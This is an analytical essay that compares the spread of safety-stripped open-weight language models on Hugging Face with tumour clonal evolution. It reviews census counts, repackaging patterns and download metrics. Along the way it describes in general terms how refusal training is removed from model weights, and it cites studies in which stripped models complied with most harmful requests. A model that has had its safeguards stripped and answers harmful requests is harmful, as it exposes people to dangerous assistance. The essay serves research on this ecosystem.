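# How people's choices spread safety-stripped AI models, and how far the comparison with cancer holds

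## How tumour cells compete, and what a safety-stripped model is

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone can download, run and change it. Major developers usually train such models to refuse harmful requests before releasing them. Other people have since published thousands of versions with that training deliberately removed. These are stripped models, though their makers tend to call them "uncensored" or "abliterated".

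Some people compare safety-stripped models to cancer cells because both have lost a restraint, both multiply, and destroying one copy leaves the others in place. Biologists have a fairly exact account of why cancer cells multiply, and it also applies to some non-living things, so the comparison can be checked part by part.

### Cancer as evolution inside one body

Biologists explain competition among tumour cells as evolution by natural selection. Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), the differences must affect how well they survive and how many offspring they leave (differences in fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in survival and reproduction (heredity). Fitness here means the average number of copies or descendants that a variant leaves relative to its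 rivals, not its health or quality. The population evolves as long as these conditions hold.

Lewontin pointed out that the conditions for natural selection specify no mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission can satisfy them just as genetic inheritance can. They also do not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, natural selection still occurs when one strain divides faster and its share of the total rises.

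Selection can act on things that don't copy themselves. Lewontin described experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues put a strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a tube with raw materials and a copying enzyme. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and the variants it copied fastest came to dominate the mixture. A variant's advantage can also depend on its surroundings. When the tube held a chemical that hinders copying, one variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original strand every 4.1, but without the chemical both doubled every minute.

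Tumours were among Lewontin's examples. In healthy adult tissue, cell division and cell loss roughly balance. Injury triggers extra division, which slows again once the tissue is repaired. In a tumour that feedback has failed, and one type of cell multiplies until it crowds out its neighbours. Somatic evolution is mutation and selection among the cells of a single body.

In *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations*, Nowell (1976) set out the model that cancer researchers still start from. A change in one normal cell gives it a growth advantage over the cells around it, and all the cells descended from it form a clone. Cells copy their DNA each time they divide, which can introduce errors, or mutations, and Nowell argued that tumour cells make more of them than normal cells do. Nearly all the resulting variants die, either because of a metabolic disadvantage or because the immune system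 destroys them. Occasionally, a variant has a further advantage over both the rest of the tumour and normal tissue, and its descendants become the majority until a variant with a greater advantage displaces them.

Part of the evidence that a tumour usually starts from one cell is that in many tumours all the cells share the same abnormal set of chromosomes. Nowell also cited the fact that each cell in a woman's body uses only one of her two X chromosomes. Which one varies between cells, but the cells within a tumour typically all use the same one. He allowed for exceptions, mainly tumours that viruses cause, where the infection may spread to adjacent cells.

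Only a few of a tumour's mutations, called drivers, raise the fitness of the cells that carry them. Passenger mutations don't affect fitness, but they spread when their cell has a driver or later acquires one. A typical tumour has two to eight mutated driver genes among dozens to hundreds of mutations in all, according to *Quantifying Clonal and Subclonal Passenger Mutations in Cancer Evolution*. In their 2012 review, *Clonal evolution in cancer*, Greaves and Maley stress that these mutations arise essentially regardless of what the genes do. Any direction in the tumour's evolution comes afterwards, from which cells leave descendants.

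Most tumour cells leave no lasting descendants. Greaves and Maley note that the cells of an advanced tumour can double in number in a day or two, while the tumour itself takes about 60 to 200 days to double. They infer that the vast majority of its cells either die before dividing or are kept from dividing by the surrounding tissue. Clones also hold each other back if a second driver mutation arises in a rival clone before the first clone has taken over, so a tumour often contains several branching lineages rather than a series of clones that each replace the last. Small early growths that never become cancers are far more common than cancers.

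### How large an advantage a driver gives

Biologists measure an advantage with a selection coefficient, written *s*. Suppose that in one round each cell either divides or drops out, and that 1,000 ordinary cells leave 1,000 cells while 1,000 cells with a driver leave 1,004. The fitness of the second group relative to the first is 1.004, and *s* is the amount above 1, which here is 0.004, or 0.4%. If nothing else changes, a clone that starts with *n* cells has *n*(1 + *s*)^*t* cells after *t* rounds.

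The 0.4% figure is an estimate from Bozic, Antal and colleagues (2010). *Accumulation of driver and passenger mutations during tumor progression* models a tumour as a population in which, at each step, a cell either divides in two or "stagnates", meaning it dies or stops dividing. Without a driver, each outcome has a probability of one half. A driver with *s* = 0.004 lowers the chance of stagnation from 50% to 49.8% and raises the chance of division to 50.2%. Since a dividing cell leaves two cells, the average cell now leaves 1.004.

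Because nobody can watch this happen in a patient over decades, Bozic and colleagues estimated *s* from mutation counts. Passengers accumulate at a steady rate, so their number indicates how much time has passed. The stronger the drivers, the faster each clone grows, the sooner one of its cells picks up the next driver, and the fewer passengers accumulate in between. The ratio of passengers to drivers can therefore be used to calculate *s*. The team fitted its formula to 14 samples of glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and got 0.004; nine pancreatic tumours gave 0.0041. It then tried the same value on people with an inherited condition that fills the colon with small growths called polyps. The model predicted an average age of 25 at entry to one clinical study, where the actual average was 24, and halving or doubling *s* made the match much worse. The model was less accurate on the number of polyps,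 predicting an average of 1.5 in a second study where doctors had found 6.7.

An advantage this small builds up slowly. At one division every three days, a clone with a 0.4% advantage grows by about 63% in a year, doubles roughly every 17 months, and after twenty years is some 16,000 times its original size. Chance matters more at the beginning. In the model, a single new cell with one driver has only about a 0.8% probability of founding a lineage that lasts, despite its advantage.

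Later estimates are much higher, some by a factor of thousands. The simulations in *Most cancers carry a substantial deleterious load due to Hill-Robertson interference* give a median of five drivers per tumour, each with an advantage of about 19%. Other groups have reported advantages of up to 1,200%. Bozic argues in *Quantification of the selective advantage of driver mutations* that much of the gap between these estimates and the 2010 figure comes from what each group chose to measure. In a tissue where cells divide and die at the same rate, net growth is zero. If a mutation cuts the death rate by 1%, its advantage is 1% measured by the death rate but infinite measured by net growth, because any growth is infinitely more than none. By net growth, a second mutation with the same effect counts as a 100% advantage because it doubles the growth, and a third counts as 50%.

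A mutation's advantage also depends on the stage of the tumour and on how the advantage is measured. In colon cancer, Bozic reports that a stem cell with a mutated KRAS gene has a 78% chance of replacing a normal neighbour and a 22% chance of being replaced by it, an advantage of 255%. The mutation also raises the rate at which the tiny pits in the gut lining that hold these cells split in two, from 0.007 to 0.07 a year, an advantage of 900%. When the same mutation follows the loss of another gene, it adds only about 35%, or at most 15% by a different estimate. Bozic recommends reporting the absolute growth rates of both the mutant and normal populations. Likewise, a claim that one kind of AI model spreads faster than another means little unless we know what was counted and which rivals it was compared with.

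### Open-weight models and what people make from them

A language model is a program that produces text, and nearly everything that distinguishes one model from another is in its weights. Developers set the weights in stages. A long first stage adjusts them until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. Later, shorter stages train the model to answer questions and follow instructions. These include safety training, which teaches the model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests.

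With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, the company keeps the weights and people send requests to its servers. An open-weight model is a set of files on the user's own machine. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights, which anyone may download and run, from full open source, where the developer also releases the training data and code. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known open-weight families. The weights alone are enough for most modifications, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people can use and modify these models without oversight by the original developer.

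A company that runs its own model can add filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Whoever runs a downloaded copy can leave these filters out. The refusals that safety training instils are part of the weights, so they are copied with the file, and makers of stripped models try to remove them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of these models, defines "uncensoring" as intentionally stripping refusal behaviour from the weights, as distinct from tampering with external filters. Amateurs can do this. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and the non-profit FAR.AI could undo the safeguards of all 21 leading open-weight models it tested. An interviewee in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) said the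 necessary equipment was an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400.

Stripped models are one kind of derivative, a published model that someone has made from another. Most methods of making derivatives are ordinary engineering with no bearing on safety. A hospital might fine-tune a model by continuing its training on the hospital's own discharge notes, which would adjust the weights to suit that work. Sometimes engineers leave the original weights alone and train a small additional set, called an adapter, which a user loads alongside the original. They can also edit weights directly, without further training, and models whose refusals were removed this way are called "abliterated".

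Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. People do it to combine abilities that different derivatives acquired separately. For example, 10a Labs found makers blending stripped models with others to improve their reasoning. Unlike a tumour cell, which has one parent, a merged model has at least two.

Compression, or quantization, stores each weight with less precision. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it can run on a decent laptop instead of specialist hardware. The answers get slightly worse, but the model is recognisably the same. Someone who compresses an existing model and publishes the result is repackaging it. 10a Labs distinguishes repackaged copies from what it calls originals, the models whose makers did the stripping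 themselves. Biologists similarly distinguish the mutation that first alters a cell from the divisions that pass the alteration on.

People share these derivatives through hosting platforms, which store models and let others find and download them. Hugging Face is the largest one for open-weight models. Each model there has its own repository, a folder of files with a descriptive page, as Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains. Uploaders can state which model theirs came from, and Hugging Face classifies the relationship as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized version. It also encourages people to publish compressed versions in separate repositories for users with limited computing power.

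The result is a family tree of the kind that cancer researchers have to reconstruct from shared mutations. It records parentage directly, so it can be used to find which models have many descendants and which have none, but it is only as good as the information uploaders supply.

Stripped models seem to meet Lewontin's conditions. They differ from one another and from the models they came from, some have far more copies than others, and an exact copy of a stripped model is also stripped. But Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, call these conditions minimal and argue that a process that meets them is less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. A tumour cell divides whether or not anyone wants it to, while a stripped model gains a copy only when somebody downloads it, compresses it, merges it or uploads it again. Spiegelman's RNA could not copy itself either, but it was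 copied by an enzyme, which has no purposes. The comparison with cancer therefore depends on what corresponds to cell division in stripped models and who does the selecting.

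## Who makes the copies

Several people handle a stripped model before it reaches its user, and each decides whether to make another copy. Most of the evidence about these people comes from a 10a Labs census of stripped models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026.

### The census

10a Labs searched Hugging Face's models and datasets for 43 terms it considered strong signs of safety removal and 12 more that depend on context, including Chinese and Japanese equivalents. It also collected everything 15 prolific producers had published. Together, these steps gave 17,727 candidate repositories, which GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, then sorted into five groups.

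| Group | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Originals, whose publisher did the stripping | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies of existing stripped models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets classed as malicious | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

Without the false positives, 12,360 repositories remain. Two-thirds of them are repackaged copies, so repackaging is by far the most common way one stripped model becomes several.

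These numbers count repositories, and one repository can hold several versions of a model, each compressed to a different degree. For *EvoCache*, a study of how to deliver compressed models to web browsers, Wang and Buyya (2026) gathered 45 model files from 12 repositories. The number of separate files behind the 8,164 copies is therefore probably much larger. The files are rarely exact duplicates. Wang and Buyya compared files of the same ordinary model that different publishers had compressed to the same degree. In 724 of 738 such groups, the publishers had no byte-identical file in common because they had used different settings and calibration data.

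10a Labs acknowledges that nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and that it didn't measure how many repositories GPT-5 put in the wrong group or how many stripped models GPT-5 missed. The search covered only public repositories on one hosting platform, so it left out sites such as ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face. It would also miss a stripped model whose publisher used none of the search terms, unless that publisher was among the 15. Other methods give different totals. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed the links between models and identified about 11,000 stripped ones.

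### From producer to application

A developer publishes a model's weights, and someone else, whom 10a Labs calls a producer, decides to strip the model and upload the result. There were at least 1,055 producers, and 61% of them published only one stripped model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the original stripped models. These 22 accounts tend to specialise. One takes 61% of its source models from Chinese developers, and another used an automated tool to strip models from 72 families in 79 days.

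Next, a repackager downloads the original, runs conversion software on it and uploads the compressed version to a different account. The producer doesn't have to agree or know. 10a Labs identified at least 1,011 repackagers and saw no sign of explicit coordination with producers. Only 24% of producers, about 250 accounts, also repackage. So as far as the census shows, roughly three-quarters of repackagers have never stripped a model themselves. In a tumour, the cell that acquires a mutation also passes it on by dividing, whereas the people who strip models and the people who copy them are usually strangers and may have different reasons for what they do.

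Repackaging is much more concentrated than production. The largest account made 2,905 of the 8,164 copies, or 36%. The second made 936 and the third 364, and together the three account for 52%. A community of about 4,000 people who convert models for Apple computers comes fourth with 218, followed by a three-person automated conversion service with 127.

These accounts choose models in different ways. According to 10a Labs, the second-largest picked models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with stripping, so its operator was choosing models because their safety training had been removed. The third-largest made more than 26,000 conversions of all kinds, of which a few hundred were of stripped models. An account like that would add copies of stripped models even if its operator had no interest in them.

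It is unclear whether the largest repackager favours stripped models or converts almost everything within reach. 10a Labs gives the percentage of each repackager's output that is stripped models, but its percentages do not fit the other evidence. It gives 6% for the third account, although 364 out of 26,000 is 1.4%. It gives 80% for the largest account, which would imply about 3,600 conversions in all, but a visitor to that account's request board put the total at 5,401 and the operator did not dispute it.

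### Conversion on request

Users can also trigger a conversion by requesting one. The largest repackager's public request board has about 3,000 discussions. According to a reply in the thread *url*, anyone who wants to try a model they see on Hugging Face can ask on the board for a compressed version that runs on ordinary hardware. 10a Labs describes such arrangements as responding to user demand rather than to producers' new releases.

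The operator gave a different account in a thread titled *Info* on the same board. The visitor asked whether people had requested all 5,401 models. The operator replied that most of them were not requests, that the service was essentially free, and that it had begun because nobody else was making the files. Another contributor, who said they lent some of their own hardware for free, added that the operator did the work in their spare time. If that is accurate, the operator chose most of the models on the account, working with what 10a Labs calls a semi-automated process.

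Users can request a copy, but the repackager decides whether to make it. On another repackager's request page, *EXL3 Quantization Requests*, the operator warns that not every request will succeed and that the choice depends on computing resources, the model's popularity, technical feasibility and priority. A model with many users is more likely to get a compressed version, which puts it within reach of more users.

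### Registries, applications and a commissioned model

Many people get compressed models from a registry, an online catalogue that lets software on their computer download a model with a single command. A model enters the registry only when someone publishes it there. 10a Labs argues that a model is not, in practice, available to application developers at scale until someone has compressed and mirrored it.

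The application developer then chooses a model by naming it in a program or in the program's instructions. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that use, recommend or default to a stripped model. When the name is built into the program, everyone who installs it also gets a copy of the model the developer chose, perhaps without knowing which model it is.

A company that sells access to both mainstream and stripped AI models commissioned the maker of a well-known family of stripped models to produce one for it, based on a 24-billion-weight model by the French developer Mistral. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face, made by the same community accounts, including the two largest, that convert hobbyists' work. On GitHub, 77 projects used either the company's paid service or the model itself. The company chose to have the model stripped, but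 the 73 copies depended on repackagers who each decided to convert it.

### Copies per original

10a Labs reports that each original is repackaged about 2.4 times on average (8,164 copies of 3,471 originals), but the copies are spread very unevenly. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per model. Those originals are under 6% of the total but led to 22% of all copies. Without this producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

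A result like that could arise in at least two ways, which repository counts can't distinguish. Users may want this producer's models more than others and ask for them one by one, in which case the models spread because of some quality they have. Or a few large repackagers may follow the account and convert whatever appears on it. The 1,800 copies would then reflect the habits of a handful of people, and a mediocre model from the same account would spread nearly as well.

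The average is also sensitive to sorting errors. If one in twenty of the repositories that GPT-5 labelled as copies were in fact originals, it would fall from 2.4 to 2.0. It is also hard to compare with the 0.4% advantage in the tumour model of Bozic and colleagues, because that advantage is per step and the 2.4 is a total on the day of counting. The originals in the census had been online for between a few days and 26 months, and many had had little time to attract copies because production jumped after late 2025. The average may well rise for the same models as they age.

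### What counts as offspring

Measuring a model's fitness requires deciding what counts as a descendant. This is obvious for a cell, but a model's descendants could be defined in at least four ways.

| Offspring | How a new one appears | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A computer fetches the files | A user, or a developer whose program fetches them |
| Repackaged copy | Someone compresses and republishes the model | The repackager, sometimes on request |
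| Derivative | Someone fine-tunes, edits or merges the model and publishes the result | The maker of the new model |
| Running instance | A computer loads the model and starts answering | Whoever operates the computer |

Downloads come closest to literal copying, since each one puts another set of files on a disk, but they are easy to inflate. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day and dropping models with fewer than 200 downloads in all. Models from before 2023 still received a disproportionate share, because outdated software went on fetching them automatically. One program for running language models, for example, downloads a small old model during routine testing, and hardly anybody uses that model for anything else. Raw counts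 would therefore place some models among the fittest because programmers forgot to remove them from their scripts. To reduce this effect, many of the paper's results count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

A second problem with downloads is deciding which model to credit. A download of a compressed copy of a stripped version of Alibaba's Qwen could count for the compressed copy, the stripped version or Qwen itself. Longpre and colleagues consider it equally valid to credit the downloaded model or its base model, and for some analyses they credit the base model and its developer. Under that rule, a stripped version counts as having no offspring, because all its downloads are added to Alibaba's total. The rule makes sense for studying which companies dominate the market. To learn whether stripping gives a model an advantage, one would have to credit the stripped version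 with its own downloads and those of its compressed copies. Cancer researchers similarly trace a clone back to the mutated cell, not all the way back to the fertilised egg.

If we count repackaged copies as offspring, the producer with 1,800 copies is far ahead of the others that 10a Labs singles out. The order changes if we count use in applications, which is about as close as the census gets to counting running instances. The model family whose maker took the commission is used in 499 of the 1,643 applications, compared with 109 for the producer with 1,800 copies. Neither measure is wrong, but copies reflect the choices of about a thousand repackagers, while applications reflect the choices of programmers.

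Compressed copies seldom have derivatives of their own. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one example, the tree of an ordinary language model from IBM contained 147 models across five generations. Of the IBM model's 18 direct children, 13 were compressed copies and five were fine-tunes. None of the compressed copies had children, and neither did three of the fine-tunes. The other 128 models in the tree all descended from the remaining two fine-tunes.

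Most of the models made directly from IBM's are compressed copies, but these have no descendants of their own. Nearly all the later generations came from two fine-tunes. The pattern seems to be general. Laufer and colleagues left compressed models out of their analysis of inheritance because they are far less likely to branch. Compressed models resemble the cells that "stagnate" in the Bozic model.

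Most repackaged copies lead to no further models, because people who want to modify a model generally go back to the uncompressed version. Growth from repackaging therefore happens only once per original, and the average of 2.4 new models per stripped model does not mean that the population more than doubles with every generation. For the number of originals to grow, people have to keep stripping models or building new ones from those already stripped.

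*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's influence by the downloads of its descendants. On this measure, merged language models scored on average 30% higher than siblings that were not merges, though the researchers caution that merging may not be the cause. The 547 merges in the census could therefore matter more than a simple count would show. Merges also make offspring harder to count. If each parent of a merge gets full credit, the population appears to have more offspring than members, and if the parents share the credit, someone has to decide how to split it.

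Running instances are the nearest equivalent to living cells, and the hardest to count, since a model can run on a home computer without sending anyone a report. The number of files also doesn't show how many instances are running. The company that commissioned the stripped model can answer many customers from its own servers with a single set of weights, and that one copy might handle more conversations than all 73 repackaged copies combined.

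### The missing comparison

If repackagers also convert ordinary fine-tuned models 2.4 times each on average, stripped models have a relative fitness of 1 and a selection coefficient *s* of zero, so stripping makes no difference to how often a model gets repackaged. If the ordinary average is 1.2, *s* is 1, and stripping doubles a model's copies. If it is 4.8, *s* is −0.5, and stripping halves them. 10a Labs counted only stripped models, so its data are compatible with all three averages.

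Research suggests that ordinary models are routinely repackaged too. In August 2026, Wang and Buyya examined the 1,000 most-downloaded repositories in a popular compressed format. Of the 100 most popular models, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers, with a median of three. IBM's model had 13 compressed copies, more than five times the average for stripped models. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups specialising in repackaging received over 22% of recent downloads on Hugging Face. One of the three, the community that converts models for Apple computers, is also the fourth-largest repackager of stripped models. At least some of the people who copy stripped models therefore do the same for models in general.

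These figures are not a fair baseline for the 2.4, however, because they mostly cover models that are popular or come from large companies. The 2.4 is an average over thousands of originals, many by people who published only one model. A fair comparison would take stripped and ordinary derivatives of the same base model, uploaded at about the same time by accounts of similar standing, and count how often other people repackaged each.

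Incomplete records on Hugging Face make the copies hard to track. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) traced 52,227 language models back to 299 base models, an average of about 175 each. Only 17% of the releases included a keyword showing how their makers had modified the base model, so the number of compressed copies among the rest is uncertain. Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of models on the platform have a parent model listed.

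## How popular stripped models are

Because uploaders' records are incomplete, researchers have to identify stripped models on Hugging Face themselves, and their totals differ. 10a Labs counted 12,360 repositories. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, and Sokhansanj (2025) counted 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. The download totals differ much more, with about 179 million for Lin and colleagues' models and 43 million for Sokhansanj's. Much of that gap comes from a few very popular models that Lin and colleagues included although nobody had stripped them.

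### How Lin and colleagues found 11,598 models

Lin and colleagues relied on what uploaders write about their models because testing every model was impractical. Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 models in June 2024, and the researchers allowed at least ten minutes to install each one, so the installations alone would have taken one computer more than 13 years. A search for 15 terms associated with uncensored models gave 15,732 results. They added more from searches for the names of popular models, from a directory of language models and from a set of web applications, for a total of 17,104 after they removed overlaps.

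They then assembled a small seed set of models with known labels. It contained 1,218 models listed in a directory or tagged by their uploaders as uncensored, and 1,218 whose official developers said they had safety-trained them. It also had 171 training datasets, some full of harmful content and some from which people had deleted every refusal.

The next step used a graph in which each point was a model or a dataset, and each link meant that someone had made one from the other. A graph neural network, a program that learns from such graphs, learned from the seed set to label each point using its own description and those of its neighbours. A model with an uninformative description could therefore get the label "uncensored" because its maker had trained it on a harmful dataset. The program labelled 11,598 of the 17,104 models (68%) "uncensored".

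The program correctly classified 98.85% of the seed models held back for testing, compared with 74% for looking for the search terms alone. But the seed set contained only clear cases, which were models that people advertise as uncensored and models whose developers advertise their safety training. Many models are neither. A raw model has had only the first, long stage of training and never learned to refuse anything, so it has no safety training to remove. Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, which covers both raw and stripped models.

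They also put 55 harmful requests to 106 of the models. Those labelled "uncensored" answered 69% of the requests, compared with 23% for the others. The label therefore reflects a real difference in behaviour, but a raw model can answer such requests as easily as a stripped one.

### The most-downloaded models

Lin and colleagues report that one uncensored model, a raw model from Mistral, had over 19 million downloads. Their ten most-downloaded models include four more raw models, all from 2021, before developers routinely gave language models safety training. Of the remaining five, two are chat models released by Mistral, and three are raw models that were fine-tuned for chat, role-play and coding. None of the ten had safety training that somebody later removed.

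These ten models nearly double the average. Lin and colleagues give a mean of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in all. The top ten account for 85 million of these, and the five raw models alone for 50 million. Without the top ten, the mean falls to about 8,100. Another 15 models had more than a million downloads each, and removing them too would bring the mean below 6,900.

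Even that is probably more than a typical model on the list gets. Only 7.91% of the models, about 900, had more than 10,000 downloads, so over nine in ten were below the published average. The models averaged seven "likes" each, and fewer than 1% had more than 100.

Lin and colleagues counted 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, a twentyfold rise, or a doubling roughly every five months. Raw models can explain little of this growth, because few organisations can afford to train one. Repackaging might explain much of it. Compressed models make up three-quarters of the 11,598, so a few accounts could have raised the monthly total steeply by automating their conversions, even if stripping itself grew more slowly.

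The start of the series is less reliable. Lin and colleagues date the first 36 uncensored models to a single day, March 2, 2022, even though these include raw models released in 2021. This is probably because, according to the 2026 revision of the download study by Longpre and colleagues, Hugging Face did not record models' creation dates before 2022.

### Sokhansanj's study

Sokhansanj looked for stripped models on Hugging Face by searching model names, tags and descriptions for 18 terms, up to September 9, 2025. Filters removed other kinds of AI, such as image generators, but kept doubtful cases. The remaining 8,608 repositories came from 1,303 accounts and had 43.1 million downloads in total, an average of about 5,000 each. Download counts were missing for 837 repositories. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone, an ordinary Alibaba model with seven billion weights, had 38.4 million downloads.

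To check whether such models do what their names suggest, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of them and to five unmodified models. GPT-5 judged whether each answer complied, and it agreed with Sokhansanj's judgement on 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One poorly trained model, which complied 39% of the time, raised the unmodified average, and the other four averaged about 14%.

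Running thousands of models would have cost too much, so Sokhansanj tested 20, one from each model family, favouring large and recent ones that appeared to be modified. The 80% result is good evidence that prominent stripped models work. Since the sample was not random, it is weaker evidence about the other 8,588, some of which were included only because their descriptions contain a word like "roleplay".

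A few accounts receive most of the downloads. In Sokhansanj's results section, the top five accounts have 60.6% of downloads, the top ten have 76.8% and the top 20 have 85.8%. The abstract understates this concentration by attributing over 60% to the top 5% of providers. That must be an error, because 5% of 1,303 accounts is 65 accounts, and their share cannot be smaller than that of the top 20.

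The account with the most repositories appears to belong to one person. It hosts 18.5% of the repositories and receives 21.5% of the downloads, so its average model is only slightly more popular than the rest. It gets so many downloads mainly because it publishes so many models. The other four accounts in the top five share 39% of downloads. Outside the top 20, nearly 1,300 accounts host almost half of the repositories and average only about 1,500 downloads per repository.

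It is unclear how many of these downloads are of compressed copies. Sokhansanj found signs of compression in 47.5% of repositories but attributed only 10.1% of downloads to them. Yet the account with 21.5% of downloads seems to specialise in converting models. Missing labels may explain the mismatch, since Sokhansanj treated models with no compression label as uncompressed.

### Why the totals differ

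| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| Data up to | July 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Models published | Since 2022 or earlier | Any date | Since January 2024 |
| Search | 15 terms, 41 model names, two other lists | 18 terms | 55 terms, 15 producers |
| Check after the search | Graph neural network | Filter for text models only | GPT-5 |
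| Compressed copies | 75% | About half | 66% |

Much of the difference comes from definitions. Lin and colleagues counted models that lack safeguards, 10a Labs counted models whose safeguards somebody had removed, and Sokhansanj counted models whose uploaders used certain words. A raw model meets the first definition but not the second. A role-play model that kept its safety training could meet the third alone.

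Keyword searches return many false matches. In the 10a Labs census, GPT-5 rejected 30% of the candidates. Sokhansanj had no such screening step, so a similar share of the 8,608 models may not be stripped. Keyword searches also miss models whose makers don't advertise what they did, and nobody knows how many there are.

All three totals include compressed copies, so none of them is a count of distinct stripped models. Without the copies, each of the two larger totals falls to between 3,000 and 4,200. The totals can't be added together, because the same repository may appear in all three.

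The studies also report different recent trends. Sokhansanj found that growth slowed in mid-2025 and suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable models to modify. 10a Labs, whose data extend six months further, found that production jumped after late 2025. A pause between major releases would fit both findings.

### What counts as a download

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the platform adds one to a model's download total whenever a computer requests one of certain files in its repository, by default a small settings file. The request can be a GET, which fetches the file, or a HEAD, which asks only for details about it. A program that sends a HEAD request to check whether its saved copy is up to date can therefore add a download without transferring any of the model. The total is not a count of people or of complete copies.

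The rule is different for GGUF, the usual format for compressed models on home computers, where every model file counts. Someone who copies an entire repository with ten compressed versions adds ten downloads, although Hugging Face expects most people to take just one file. Totals can also be too low. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a model can have users and still show zero downloads if their software never requests one of the files that count.

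Repeat downloads also add to the total. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, the platform doesn't merge repeat downloads by the same user, so a company that starts 100 new servers a day and fetches the same model on each adds 100 downloads a day. Some people also download a model repeatedly to improve its ranking, according to AI World. Longpre and colleagues used internal Hugging Face data, in which the company with 100 servers would add at most one download a day. Lin and colleagues and Sokhansanj used the public figures, which include repeat downloads.

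Some errors in download counts are larger than any figure in the studies of stripped models. In *Report*, a complaint on one model's page, llama-anon asked whether Hugging Face's counter was faulty after it showed 758 million downloads in a month. That is nearly 18 times the all-time total for all of Sokhansanj's models combined.

Automated traffic probably inflates download counts more for ordinary models than for stripped ones. Company pipelines and software tests tend to use well-known official models, while about half of the repositories in Sokhansanj's study contain files in a format meant for home computers. If so, stripped models' share of human users is larger than their share of downloads. No study has measured this.

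Download counts also depend on the period they cover. Hugging Face gives downloads for the last 30 days by default and all-time totals only on request. All-time totals favour old models. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), Hugging Face's mid-year review listed no model from 2026 among the 25 most downloaded. Stripped models are mostly recent, so all-time totals understate their current popularity. Recent figures would suit them better, but monthly figures fluctuate, and a model that was popular for six weeks can look important or unused depending on the month.

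All-time totals can also fall. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a developer who records the figures daily showed that the totals for three popular models fell by between 3.6% and 10.4% over five days in June 2026. A Hugging Face employee called it a known issue but did not explain the cause. One model's total fell by 1.7 million, and only a handful of stripped models have ever had that many downloads.

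### Stripped models and the whole platform

Downloads on Hugging Face are concentrated in a small number of models. About half of its more than two million models have fewer than 200 downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026). Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models, or about one in 650, account for 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face's review attributes that 49.6% to only 200 models, which seems to be a misreading. Longpre and colleagues combined the 200 most-downloaded models from each of 265 weeks, which gave 2,875 different models.

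Downloads were still concentrated in a few models in 2026. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman (2026) found that among the 3,000 most-downloaded models on July 9, the top ten had 24.8% of the downloads and the top 100 had 53.4%. The most popular, with 255 million downloads, turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. It doesn't hold conversations, so there would be little point in stripping it.

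Sokhansanj's 43 million downloads of stripped models are about 2% of the 2.2 billion downloads that Longpre and colleagues analysed over nearly the same period. Their paper also gives a total of 1.7 billion, which would make the share 2.5%. Both percentages are probably too high, because the 43 million includes repeat downloads and the platform totals mostly don't. Lin and colleagues' figure of 179 million would raise the share to 8%, but leaving out their top ten brings it down to about 4%.

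A platform-wide share is also a poor measure of how many people choose a stripped model when they want a chatbot. Models with fewer than a billion weights received 83% of all-time downloads, according to the AI Wire's summary, and most of them aren't chatbots. The models in Sokhansanj's study most commonly have about eight billion weights. In 2025, text-generating models received about a fifth of downloads among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined in detail. If that fraction held across the platform and over time, text models would have had around 440 million downloads, and stripped models would account for about 10% of those.

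That 10% is probably a considerable overestimate, again because it divides public download counts, which include repeat downloads, by a total that excludes them. By public counts, Alibaba's Qwen family alone had nearly a billion downloads by March 2026, more than double the estimated total of 440 million for all text models.

Stripped models make up about 0.4% of the repositories on Hugging Face but get perhaps 2% of the downloads, so the average stripped model appears to be downloaded four or five times as often as the average model. This is weak evidence that stripping itself makes a model popular, because the platform average includes a vast number of abandoned experiments that nobody repackaged or promoted.

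### One stripped model and its parent

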